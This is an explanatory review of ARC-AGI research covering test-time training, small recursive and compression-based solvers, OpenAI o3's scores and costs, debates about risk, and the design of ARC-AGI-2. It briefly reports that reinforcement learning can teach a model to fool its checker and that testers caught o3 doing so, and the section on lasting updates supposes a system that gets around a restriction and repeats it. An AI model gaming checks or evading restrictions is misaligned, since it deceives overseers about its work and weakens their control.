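In test-time training, the solver briefly trains its neural network on the examples of one puzzle, answers that puzzle, and restores the original network before the next one. Greenblatt and Berman, by contrast, raised the scores of language models without changing the models. Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the winning scores in both the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

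A network's weights are the numbers that determine its output, and training adjusts them so that correct answers become more probable. Developers normally finish training before they release a model. Worked examples that a user later puts in the prompt affect the model's answer but don't change its weights.

### One puzzle, step by step

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail. The invented puzzle below, in which every coloured cell moves one cell to the right, shows how it works.

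```
Example A         Example B         Example C         Test

1 0 0   0 1 0     0 0 0   0 0 0     0 3 0   0 0 3     0 0 0   ? ? ?
0 0 0 → 0 0 0     2 0 0 → 0 2 0     0 0 0 → 0 0 0     0 4 0 → ? ? ?
0 0 0   0 0 0     0 2 0   0 0 2     3 0 0   0 3 0     4 0 0   ? ? ?
```

1. **Fine-tune beforehand.** The researchers took Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on synthetic puzzles similar to ARC's. Some came from existing programs that make new grids for the 400 public training puzzles. Others came from 6,426 programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote. This step happens only once.
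2. **Leave one example out.** The solver can't train on the test grid, because it doesn't have the answer. But it does have the answers to A, B and C. It can treat C as the question, with A and B as the examples, and check the network's prediction against C's real output. Leaving out A or B instead gives two more small puzzles.
3. **Enlarge the set.** The solver rotates, reflects and recolours the small puzzles and changes the order of their examples, to make up to 250 of them. Here is the puzzle that leaves out C, after a quarter turn clockwise and a change of colours:

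```
Example A         Example B         Question C and its known answer

0 0 6   0 0 0     0 8 0   0 0 0     5 0 0   0 0 0
0 0 0 → 0 0 6     8 0 0 → 0 8 0     0 0 5 → 5 0 0
0 0 0   0 0 0     0 0 0   8 0 0     0 0 0   0 0 5
```

   The cells now move down instead of right, but one rule still explains all the grids.

4. **Train a small adapter.** The solver leaves the 8 billion original weights alone and adds an adapter, a much smaller set of extra weights. It goes through the small puzzles twice, adjusting the adapter to reduce this quantity:

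```
loss = − Σ log P(correct output grid | earlier examples, input grid)
```

   The loss falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct grids.

5. **Predict under several transformations.** The solver rotates and reflects the real puzzle, predicts an answer to each version, and turns the answers back the right way round.
6. **Vote.** It picks the three most common answers from each transformation, then submits the two most common overall. For this puzzle, one of them should have the 4s one cell further right.
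7. **Discard the adapter.** The next puzzle starts again from the model that step 1 produced.

On a single data-centre graphics processor, this took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles, or roughly seven minutes each.

The vote partly makes up for the solver's inability to check a predicted grid against the examples. A network that has learned the rule should give the same answer in every orientation of the puzzle, while mistakes are more likely to vary. In the researchers' tests, voting scored almost as well as always choosing the right answer when it was among the predictions.

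### What the experiments found

Akyürek and colleagues developed the method on 80 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, with 20 from each of four difficulty levels. Test-time training raised accuracy on these by 27.5 percentage points, or 22 puzzles. They also report a roughly sixfold improvement, from 5 to 29 puzzles, which would be a gain of 24 rather than 22. They then changed one part of the method at a time, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

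| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Training only on the left-out grid, not on the other examples' outputs as well | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 22 |
| Training on separate pairs of grids instead of small puzzles | 18 |
| No rotations, reflections or other transformations in training | 13 |

The transformations mattered most, probably because three or four examples are too few to train on alone. Training on separate pairs also did much worse than training on small puzzles, where the network practises working out a rule from some examples and applying it to another, as the test requires.

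The main results come from larger sets and the 8-billion-parameter model. The last three results in the table use networks that Li and colleagues had trained to predict grids or write programs.

| System | Set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model without test-time training | public evaluation | 18.3% |
| The same model with test-time training | public evaluation | 47.1% |
| Li and colleagues' grid predictor with test-time training | public evaluation | 53.0% |
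| That system combined with Li and colleagues' program writer | public evaluation | 61.9% |
| Combined system, as submitted to ARC Prize | semi-private | 47.5% |

Akyürek and colleagues point out that 61.9% is close to the average human score of 60.2% on the public evaluation puzzles. But the combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles, which its developers had not seen. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that these puzzles may differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that the public puzzles may have been in Llama's original training data, and that they had used 80 of those puzzles to choose their settings. The 47.5% score is therefore the better guide to performance on new puzzles.

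The gain from 18.3% to 47.1% is still good evidence that the brief training works, because both figures come from the same fine-tuned model on the same puzzles, though the second also includes the benefit of voting. Test-time training also helped with puzzles that had seemed better suited to programs. Li and colleagues' grid predictor originally solved 42% of the puzzles that their program writer could solve, and with the new method it solved 73.5%.

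The researchers also tried test-time training on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks mostly in ordinary language. With ten examples per task and no fine-tuning beforehand, average accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. The tasks with the largest gains included matching brackets and putting adjectives in the right order. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which requires several steps.

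### MindsAI and the ARChitects

MindsAI used test-time training to win the 2023 ARCathon, a year before Akyürek and colleagues published their results, and again for its ineligible 55.5% entry in 2024. Cole and Osman explain the method in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, which gives a later private-set score of 58%. They started with LongT5, a language model that processes the whole puzzle before it begins to answer, and trained it on computer code, language tasks and artificial puzzles. For some of these puzzles, they also trained it to name the operations that had produced the grids.

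Like Akyürek and colleagues, MindsAI left out one example at a time, transformed the puzzles and chose answers by voting. Voting multiplied the score on the private set by about 2.6, and test-time training multiplied the result by about three.

Cole and Osman also explain why changing the weights might work better than putting the examples in a prompt. Suppose a puzzle asks for the colour of the one line that crosses no others, and in the first few examples that line is also the thinnest. A network that starts by comparing thickness may ignore where the lines cross, and then lack the information it needs to correct its mistake. Training on an example where the thinnest line is the wrong answer can change which features of the grid the network uses.

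The ARChitects won first prize in 2024 with a score of 53.5%, using an 8-billion-parameter language model from NVIDIA and a different way of finding and choosing answers. A language model builds a grid one symbol at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next symbol. The ARChitects' software explored every sequence whose total probability stayed above a cut-off, so it found all the likely grids without generating the same one repeatedly.

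To choose between the candidates, the software had the model calculate how probable each one was in several transformed versions of the puzzle, then combined the results by multiplication. Suppose there are two candidates and two versions:

| Candidate | Upright | Rotated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

X looks better in the upright puzzle, but the method selects Y because it is plausible in both versions. A vote counts only how often the model produced each answer, while this method also uses the probabilities the model assigned to the answers it didn't choose.

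### NVARC and synthetic puzzles

The 2025 competition used the harder ARC-AGI-2. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won with 24.03% on the private set, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%.

NVIDIA explains that language models that reason at length were too slow for the competition's time limit. The team therefore used large models beforehand to create practice puzzles, and trained a small model that would run quickly in the competition. According to NVARC, this produced about 103,000 synthetic puzzles, which rotation, recolouring and similar changes expanded to 3.2 million. The final entry combined improved versions of the ARChitects' solver, running on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the Tiny Recursive Model.

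*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how the larger of these two solvers works. For each puzzle, it trains a new adapter on 128 transformed copies of the examples. It then searches for answers in 16 versions of each test grid and keeps every answer with a probability above 0.2, so each version supplies at most four candidates. Finally, it ranks the candidates by how often the search found them and how probable they are in eight more versions.

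The model began as Qwen3, a general-purpose language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but NVARC cut its vocabulary to 16 symbols. These are the ten colours and a few markers for things like the end of a row. With only these symbols, the model can't write a sentence or a computer virus.

Training on more puzzles does not always improve results. Nguyen and Trinh continued training the released NVARC model on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles, and its average score on the ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set rose from 29% to 32%. They also generated 95,993 new puzzles and checked that each one ruled out a list of similar rules, but no model trained on these did better than the one trained on real puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues were similarly surprised to find that leaving out the puzzles by GPT-4 and GPT-4o improved their results after test-time training.

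By late 2026, reasoning models had become fast enough to run on the same computers within the same time limit. The best one that Nguyen and Trinh tested worked through each puzzle in text and checked programs on the examples, without training on the individual puzzle. It scored 56.67% on the semi-private set, compared with 34.86% for their best run with the NVARC model.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

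With 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model is about a thousandth the size of the models that Akyürek and colleagues and the ARChitects used. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reports 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, in both cases on public evaluation puzzles. The model has no knowledge of language. Its two-layer network runs repeatedly on a question *x*, a current answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*, which are numbers that don't directly represent a grid:

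```
start with a rough answer y and notes z
repeat 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        update z from x, y and z    (6 times)
        update y from y and z       (once)
```

This makes 336 passes through the same small network. During training, the software compares the answer with the correct grid after each outer round, so the network learns to improve an imperfect answer.

Each puzzle also has an identifier, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. The model learns from a puzzle's examples during training, and the identifier then indicates which puzzle it is solving. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that accuracy collapsed without the correct identifier, so the model can't solve a new puzzle without more training. The paper also found that the model reached most of its performance after the first recursive step, so the later steps may matter less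 at test time than the design suggests.

Training the Tiny Recursive Model took about three days on four data-centre processors, far beyond the limits of the Kaggle competition. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes how to work within those limits by training the model on public puzzles first, then briefly on the competition's own puzzles. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) tested the model and another small network with five amounts of pretraining and four amounts of test-time training. More test-time training raised the ARC-AGI-1 score in every case. Comparing two designs can therefore be misleading if one had more training.

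The scores on public puzzles may also be too high. The Tiny Recursive Model builds on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), whose developers reported 41% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% when ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private set.

### CompressARC

CompressARC starts with random weights and trains on one puzzle, including the test input but not its answer. It has only 76,000 parameters. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) reports that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each. An ordinary image-processing network trained under the same restrictions solved 0.75%.

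The method looks for the shortest description of the puzzle. One could describe the puzzle about moving cells by listing every cell of its seven known grids, but it is shorter to list only the inputs and add that each output is its input moved one cell to the right. The description can include any grid as the missing test output, but it is shortest when the same rule produces that grid too, which gives the correct answer.

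CompressARC has no list of possible rules to search. Its network turns a set of numbers, *z*, into all the grids of the puzzle at once, and training reduces a sum:

```
loss = information stored in z + information needed to correct the known grids
```

Storing each grid separately would make the first term large, and ignoring the examples would make the second large. The network can keep both small by storing what the grids have in common.

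In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on its position. After 50 training steps, CompressARC drew the dividing lines correctly. After 200, it filled the boxes with blocks of colour, and after 350, most of the colours were right. The researchers then found that *z* contained the positions of the lines and a table matching directions to colours.

CompressARC still started with some priors. Liao and Gu designed the network to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and used the public training puzzles to improve the design.

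### Learning that lasts for one puzzle

An AI system that kept learning after its release could acquire dangerous skills or tendencies that it lacked when its developers tested it. Test-time training raises part of this concern. The model that scored 18.3% on ARC scored 47.1% with a few minutes of training per puzzle, so a test of the original model would have badly underestimated what it could do. Someone with a few worked examples of a harmful task might get a similar improvement by training a model on them.

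The gap would probably be smaller for most tasks. ARC puzzles are easy to rotate and recolour, which turns three examples into hundreds, and the researchers had already trained the model on many similar puzzles. On BIG-Bench Hard, where they had neither advantage, the gain was about seven points.

Test-time training provides much weaker evidence about autonomy or goal pursuit. The designers decide what the network trains on, what counts as success and when training stops. The training rewards only predicting correct grids. If it also produced an unwanted tendency, that tendency would disappear when the adapter was discarded.

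A programmer could easily save the adapter instead of discarding it. If a solver carried its updates into every later task, its skills could accumulate, but they could also interfere with each other. The experiments with a shared adapter give some idea of both effects, although the researchers trained it on all the tasks together instead of one after another. Sharing lowered the ARC score, perhaps because the puzzles look alike but follow conflicting rules. It raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, where practice on logic problems with five objects also helped with those with three.

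Developers would also have to repeat safety tests after release, because earlier results would apply only to the model as it was when tested. Two copies that had done different work could behave differently. An unwanted tendency could carry over from one task to the next, and further training could strengthen it before anyone noticed, so developers would need to keep earlier versions to return to.

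Some ARC research already uses updates that last longer. The SOAR system writes programs to solve puzzles, then trains its language model on its own attempts. ARC Prize (2025) reports that this raised open-source models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 to as high as 52%. The model also gets better at writing programs for later puzzles, but people still supply the puzzles and the test of success.

Lasting updates alone would not make a system pursue its own goals. Even if NVARC's model kept every adapter for years, it would still only predict coloured grids, because its training would reward nothing else. The risk would be greater for a general-purpose system that could act on other computers and was rewarded in training for completing long tasks. If such a system once succeeded by getting around a restriction, a lasting update could make it more likely to do the same in its next task.

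## OpenAI o3 and its high-compute scores

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 75.7% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 87.5% with far more computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same set earlier that year. Greenblatt and Berman had improved on that 5% with software written for ARC, whereas o3 worked from a very simple prompt.

Like its predecessor o1, o3 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in a written chain of thought before it answers. Longer chains take more test-time compute, the computation used to answer rather than to train. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a list by Mike Knoop in which o1-preview scored 21%, o1 at its high setting 32%, and the costlier o1 pro about 50%.

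### The December 2024 test

OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test o3 before its release and chose two settings for the test. At the low setting, o3 made six attempts, which ARC Prize calls samples, at each puzzle. At the high setting, it made 1,024.

| Set | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 335,000 | 1.3 |
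| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 57 million | 13.8 |
| Public, 400 puzzles | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 278,000 | not reported |
| Public, 400 puzzles | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 24 million | not reported |

On the semi-private puzzles, samples averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings. The high setting used 170 times as many samples but took only about ten times as long, which means many of them must have run in parallel. On the public puzzles, samples were half as long at the high setting as at the low one, and ARC Prize does not explain the difference.

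The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* the day after the announcement, understood the samples to be independent attempts, with the most common answer submitted. Suppose o3 draws the right grid in 10% of its attempts at a puzzle, and no single wrong grid in more than 5%. In six attempts, the right grid has only a 47% chance of appearing. In 1,024 attempts, it should appear about 102 times and any wrong grid at most about 51 times, so the right grid will almost certainly be the most common answer. But extra attempts can't help with a puzzle on which the model usually makes the same mistake.

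The extra computation raised the semi-private score by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for each doubling of the samples. Greenblatt had gained about three points per doubling by having GPT-4o write more programs, though he started from a much lower score, with more easy puzzles left to solve. With only 100 puzzles in the set, the scores are also imprecise, and o3 could have scored eight points above or below its 75.7% on a different, equally hard set.

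OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 puzzles according to Mitchell. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped. Mitchell also objected in principle that a solver should not need practice on ARC itself, because ARC was supposed to require only core knowledge. She made the same objection to the 2024 competition winners.

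Even at the high setting, o3 failed about 34 of the 400 public puzzles, including some that people find easy. In one of ARC Prize's examples, the solver had to draw lines between single blue squares and color blue any rectangle that a line crossed.

### One run at three prices

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so the published costs rely on the prices of other models:

```
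cost per puzzle = tokens used × price per token / number of puzzles
```

ARC Prize started with about $60 per million tokens, the price of o1. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro. For the semi-private puzzles, these prices give the following costs:

| Price per million tokens | Low setting, total | Low setting, per puzzle | High setting, total | High setting, per puzzle |
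|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (o1) | $2,010 | $20 | $342,000 | $3,420 |
| $600 (o1-pro) | $20,100 | $201 | $3.42 million | $34,200 |
| $80 (o3-pro) | $2,680 | $27 | $456,000 | $4,560 |

The March revision led to headlines such as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. That article quotes Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, who calculated that o3 had written about 43 million words per puzzle at the high setting, nearly as many as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains.

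The o1-pro price may have been a poor guide to o3's cost. According to Interconnects, o1 pro probably also produced several answers and chose one by vote. If its higher price covered those extra answers, applying that price to every token of every o3 sample would count the cost of multiple samples twice.

Some published cost figures are inconsistent. ARC Prize's table still lists $66,772 for the low setting on the public puzzles. That setting used 111 million tokens, which makes the rate about $600 per million, so this row still uses the o1-pro price. ARC Prize's original figure was $6,677. At the o3-pro price, the cost would be about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle instead of the $167 listed. *ARC-AGI-2* gives costs of $200 and $20,000 per puzzle for the two settings on the semi-private set. The $200 matches the o1-pro price, but the $20,000 matches none of the three prices.

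Whether o3 qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard depends on which model's price is used to estimate its cost, because the leaderboard allowed developers to spend at most $10,000 on the 400 public and 100 semi-private puzzles together. At the low setting, the two runs cost about $8,700 at the o1 price, $11,600 at the o3-pro price and $87,000 at the o1-pro price.

By comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. Since developers could now raise their scores by using more computation, ARC Prize began to require a measure of efficiency, such as cost, with every score.

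### Chollet's search hypothesis

In ARC Prize's report on the test, Chollet suggested how o3 might work. He thought of an ordinary language model as storing small programs absorbed from human writing, then retrieving and applying one in response to a prompt. This can work very well on familiar tasks, but an unfamiliar task may need a new combination of programs, which earlier models could not put together while answering.

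Chollet proposed that o3 found new combinations by searching through possible chains of thought, perhaps in the way that AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, searches through possible moves. Applied to a puzzle, such a search might go like this:

1. The language model writes several possible first steps.
2. An evaluator, which is another model, estimates how promising each one is.
3. The system continues from the best steps, and goes back to an earlier one if a line of reasoning fails.
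4. It answers with the completed chain that the evaluator rates highest.

This would make o3 a form of program search in which the programs are instructions in ordinary language. Chollet saw two weaknesses in this approach. Unlike Python programs, these instructions need another model to judge them, and that model might be wrong about unfamiliar puzzles. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled.

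OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked, and Chollet said his account of it was speculation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in Interconnects that one model writing one chain of thought at a time could explain the results. At o1's price, a cost of about $5,000 per puzzle implied some 80 million tokens. People assumed a more elaborate search because that was far too many for a single chain, but divided among 1,024 samples it was only about 78,000 tokens each. ARC Prize's reported token counts give a lower figure, about 56,000 per sample.

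Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that it had trained o3 by reinforcement learning, which supports Lambert. In this training, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer, software checks the answer, and successful chains become more probable. Over many problems, the model can learn to notice its mistakes, split a problem into parts, or abandon an approach that isn't working. It can also learn to fool the checker, and testers later caught o3 doing this.

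The paper compares o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. o1-ioi followed a procedure designed by engineers. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem, and other software grouped the programs by their behaviour on test inputs and ranked them to choose 50 submissions. o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. For o3, OpenAI generated only about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

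On some difficult problems, o3 wrote a slow, simple program and used it to check the answers of a faster one. OpenAI's engineers had not designed this strategy. The paper says such strategies emerged during reinforcement learning. This makes Chollet's claim about human-written chains doubtful, although OpenAI did not describe all the training data.

These experiments used other versions of o3, which could run code, so they do not prove how the December model solved grids. But OpenAI describes no search tree, and the token counts can be explained without one. Chollet may have been right in a looser sense, since a model that tries a rule in its chain of thought, finds that it fails on the second example and tries another is still searching for a rule.

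### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed it was a different model from the one in the December test, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model, unlike o3-preview, could process images. It also had less test-time compute available and had received further training for chat and other products. OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC, though the model had probably seen some of the public puzzles.

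ARC Prize's first tests gave these results on the semi-private sets:

| Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| Medium | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |

At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before the tests timed out or failed. It got 82% of those right, but it tended to finish the easier puzzles first, so ARC Prize did not count this as a score. In *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, ARC Prize reports a later run that scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1, at $0.50 per puzzle, and 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

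The released o3 never matched the preview's 75.7%. OpenAI had changed the model, its training and the available computation together, so the scores don't show which change mattered most. But the preview's training on ARC puzzles and its enormous computing budget explain only part of the improvement over GPT-4o, because the released o3 scored about twelve times as high as GPT-4o without direct ARC training, at fifty cents a puzzle.

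### Breakthrough or costly search

Chollet called the December result "a genuine breakthrough". He argued mainly that larger models alone had achieved very little on ARC, even though, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, developers had scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. He concluded that no amount of extra computation would have made GPT-4 perform like o3, and that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

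Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud of Lab42, which had run the ARCathons, disagreed. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that program search can solve all ARC puzzles, because the solver only has to combine operations from a small set and can test each combination before answering.

Most real problems do not allow this. A robot that presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a mistake in driving can cause a serious accident. The robot could practise in a simulation, but only if somebody already understood the situation well enough to simulate it. Deciding how to represent the problem is often the hardest part, and ARC's format does that for the solver. Pfister and Jud concluded that o3's score came from stored knowledge and a compute-intensive search, and did not demonstrate intelligence.

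Their criticism of the benchmark is convincing, especially since brute-force solvers had already solved about half of the private puzzles. Their explanation of o3 is weaker, because it relies on Chollet's guess about how o3 searches and does not fit the low-compute setting well. If o3 had rejected one rule every 300 tokens, it would have considered about 1,100 rules per puzzle across its six samples. The 142 operations in icecuber's solver can be combined into nearly three million three-step programs. If o3 scored 75.7% after trying so few rules, its guesses must have been much better than those of a brute-force search.

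Mitchell had also called the high setting brute force, but then decided the term was wrong because the language model chose intelligently what to write. She was more interested in whether o3 had learned ideas it could use elsewhere. She recalled a neural network that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. When researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, the network played far worse, which suggested it had never learned what a paddle was.

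Mitchell and her colleagues later looked for similar shortcuts in o3. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, by Beger, Fu and colleagues, used ConceptARC, a collection of simple puzzles that each involve one idea. In a puzzle about top and bottom, o3 drew the correct grid, but the rule it gave did not mention top or bottom and failed on two of the worked examples. ARC's scoring would have counted this answer as correct. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) therefore evaluated both the grids and the rules given by o3, two other models and people.

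Ord questioned the comparison with o1 in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), pointing out that OpenAI's chart never showed the two models using the same amount of computation. At their low settings, o3 used more than ten times as much as o1. The horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the cost, and a steady rise in score could require an enormous increase in spending. Ord thought o3 was probably more efficient than o1, but considered the public data weak evidence of how much more.

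The released o3's low scores on ARC-AGI-2 show that Chollet's description of its adaptability was too generous, since the benchmark kept the same format and only made the rules more complicated. But this limit on reasoning models did not last. The programmer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 about eight months after o3's release.

### What people concluded about risk and timelines

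Chollet wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI, but he did not consider o3 artificial general intelligence. It still failed very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at the high setting.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated the announcement in a thread called *o3*, and several doubted that the gains would carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's best results were in mathematics, programming and ARC, where a computer can check the answers and so give reinforcement learning a clear reward signal. One commenter asked whether o3 could run a business over the long term, set up a working online service without help, or tell when somebody was conning it.

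Others thought that progress on checkable tasks was reason enough to worry. OpenAI had improved quickly on several kinds of these tasks, and these commenters saw no obvious reason why gains from the same training should stop at human level. One believed that o3 mainly lacked agency and a memory of past events, that developers could add both fairly easily, and that dangerous general intelligence would follow soon.

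They also disagreed about how fast AI was improving. OpenAI had announced o3 only three months after o1, but one participant pointed out that rumours of an early version of o1 had circulated since November 2023, so the real interval was probably more than a year.

Ord thought cost made the progress look faster than it was. In his Forethought essay, he estimated that the cost of a given AI result had been falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, the high setting would take about five years to become a thousand times cheaper and compete with a person on cost. He concluded that OpenAI had given an early look at what would be affordable in 2030.

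Most of that fall in cost happened within a year. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per puzzle in December 2025, according to an ARC Prize announcement that Willison quotes. That was about 1/390 of the cost of o3-preview's high setting, and only a few times what people charged.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, was already complete when OpenAI announced o3, so its chair added a note. The chair treated the results as evidence that progress might remain fast or accelerate, and connected them with cyberattacks, biological attacks and the loss of human control over AI. But the chair also wrote that o3's real-world effects were still unknown and that there was not enough information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

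The chair's note relied on tests of programming and science as well as ARC. The programming results were more useful for judging danger, because finding and repairing faults in unfamiliar code takes some of the same skills as attacking it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o3 scored 71.7%, compared with 48.9% for o1.

o3's ARC score was also more informative than Greenblatt's because OpenAI's model was better at mathematics and programming as well as ARC's grid puzzles. Judging its risks still required other tests, and OpenAI offered safety and security researchers early access to its new models so they could run their own.

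## ARC-AGI-2 and the reporting of cost per task

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after OpenAI announced o3. The new puzzles used the same coloured grids and allowed the same two attempts, but systems that had done well on the first version scored close to zero. ARC Prize also began publishing each result's cost beside its score, so that readers could see how much computation it had used.

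### Changes from the first version

Chollet and his colleagues had started work on a second version in late 2021, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*. One of their main concerns was that brute force had succeeded in the 2020 contest. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, explains that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning, which makes them vulnerable to exhaustive search. The designers therefore removed every puzzle that any team had solved in 2020 and added puzzles that need more steps.

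ARC-AGI-2 was also meant to distinguish better between high scorers. Capable people could solve more than 97% of the first version without much effort, so a system that matched them and one that was much better would have scored nearly the same.

The public puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI seemed easier than the hidden ones, which made scores on the two sets hard to compare. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers used results from human testers to divide the puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets of nearly equal difficulty, with average human accuracy differing by at most one percentage point. If a solver does much better on the public set than on the other two, its developers have probably fitted it to the public puzzles.

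The new puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and more ideas to combine. The paper describes four sources of difficulty:

- Several rules at once: in one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into the hole with the same shape.
- Steps that depend on earlier steps: in another, the solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the last one ended up.
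- Rules that depend on context: shapes may have to stack up on the left or the right, for example, depending on the colour of their outlines.
- Symbols that the puzzle itself defines: some shapes act as a key to what the solver should do with the others.

People need longer for these puzzles too. The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives an average of 2.7 minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the time for the same puzzles at about 5 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version.

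### A puzzle with a key

Reasoning models had great trouble with puzzles that use a key. The invented puzzle below is a small version of a real one, in which the number of holes in a shape determines its colour.

```
Example input           Example output          Test input

2 2 2 2 2 0 3 3 3       2 2 2 2 2 0 3 3 3       4 4 4 0 8 8 8 8 8
2 0 2 0 2 0 3 0 3       2 0 2 0 2 0 3 0 3       4 0 4 0 8 0 8 0 8
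2 2 2 2 2 0 3 3 3       2 2 2 2 2 0 3 3 3       4 4 4 0 8 8 8 8 8
1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1       1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1       1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
5 5 5 5 0 0 5 5 5   →   3 3 3 3 0 0 2 2 2       5 5 5 5 0 0 5 5 5
5 0 0 5 0 0 5 0 5       3 0 0 3 0 0 2 0 2       5 0 0 5 0 0 5 0 5
5 5 5 5 0 0 5 5 5       3 3 3 3 0 0 2 2 2       5 5 5 5 0 0 5 5 5
0 0 0 0 0 0 5 0 5       0 0 0 0 0 0 2 0 2       0 0 0 0 0 0 5 0 5
0 0 0 0 0 0 5 5 5       0 0 0 0 0 0 2 2 2       0 0 0 0 0 0 5 5 5
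```

The shapes above the line of 1s show which colour goes with each number of holes. In the example, the shape with two holes has colour 2 and the shape with one hole has colour 3. Below the line, the solver has to count the holes in each grey shape (colour 5) and recolour it to match. The grey shape on the left has a single hole, two cells wide, so it becomes 3. The one on the right has two holes, so it becomes 2.

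The test has the same grey shapes but a different key. One hole now means colour 4 and two holes mean colour 8, so the correct answer has 4s on the left and 8s on the right. A solver that copied the colours from the example would use 3 and 2. A solver that gave each grey shape the colour of the key shape on the opposite side would get the example right and the test wrong.

No leading system had solved the real puzzle when ARC Prize (2025) announced ARC-AGI-2. The models looked for symmetry, tried mirroring and other transformations, and noticed which elements were connected, but they did not treat the shapes as symbols. The same models could consistently find and apply rules when a puzzle had only one, or very few, that applied to the whole grid.

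Keys also make tasks harder for program search. No fixed colour change works in both grids, so a program has to find the key, count the holes in each grey shape, look up the colour and apply it. That takes at least four steps, even if the programmer has included an operation for counting holes.

### The human study

ARC Prize wanted evidence that ordinary people could still solve the puzzles. Between November 2024 and May 2025, it tested 407 members of the public in a conference room, up to 34 at a time, each working alone at a computer. It paid them $115 to $150 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved. Over 515 sessions, they made 13,405 attempts at test grids, and 62% of the attempts were correct. The median successful attempt took 2.2 minutes.

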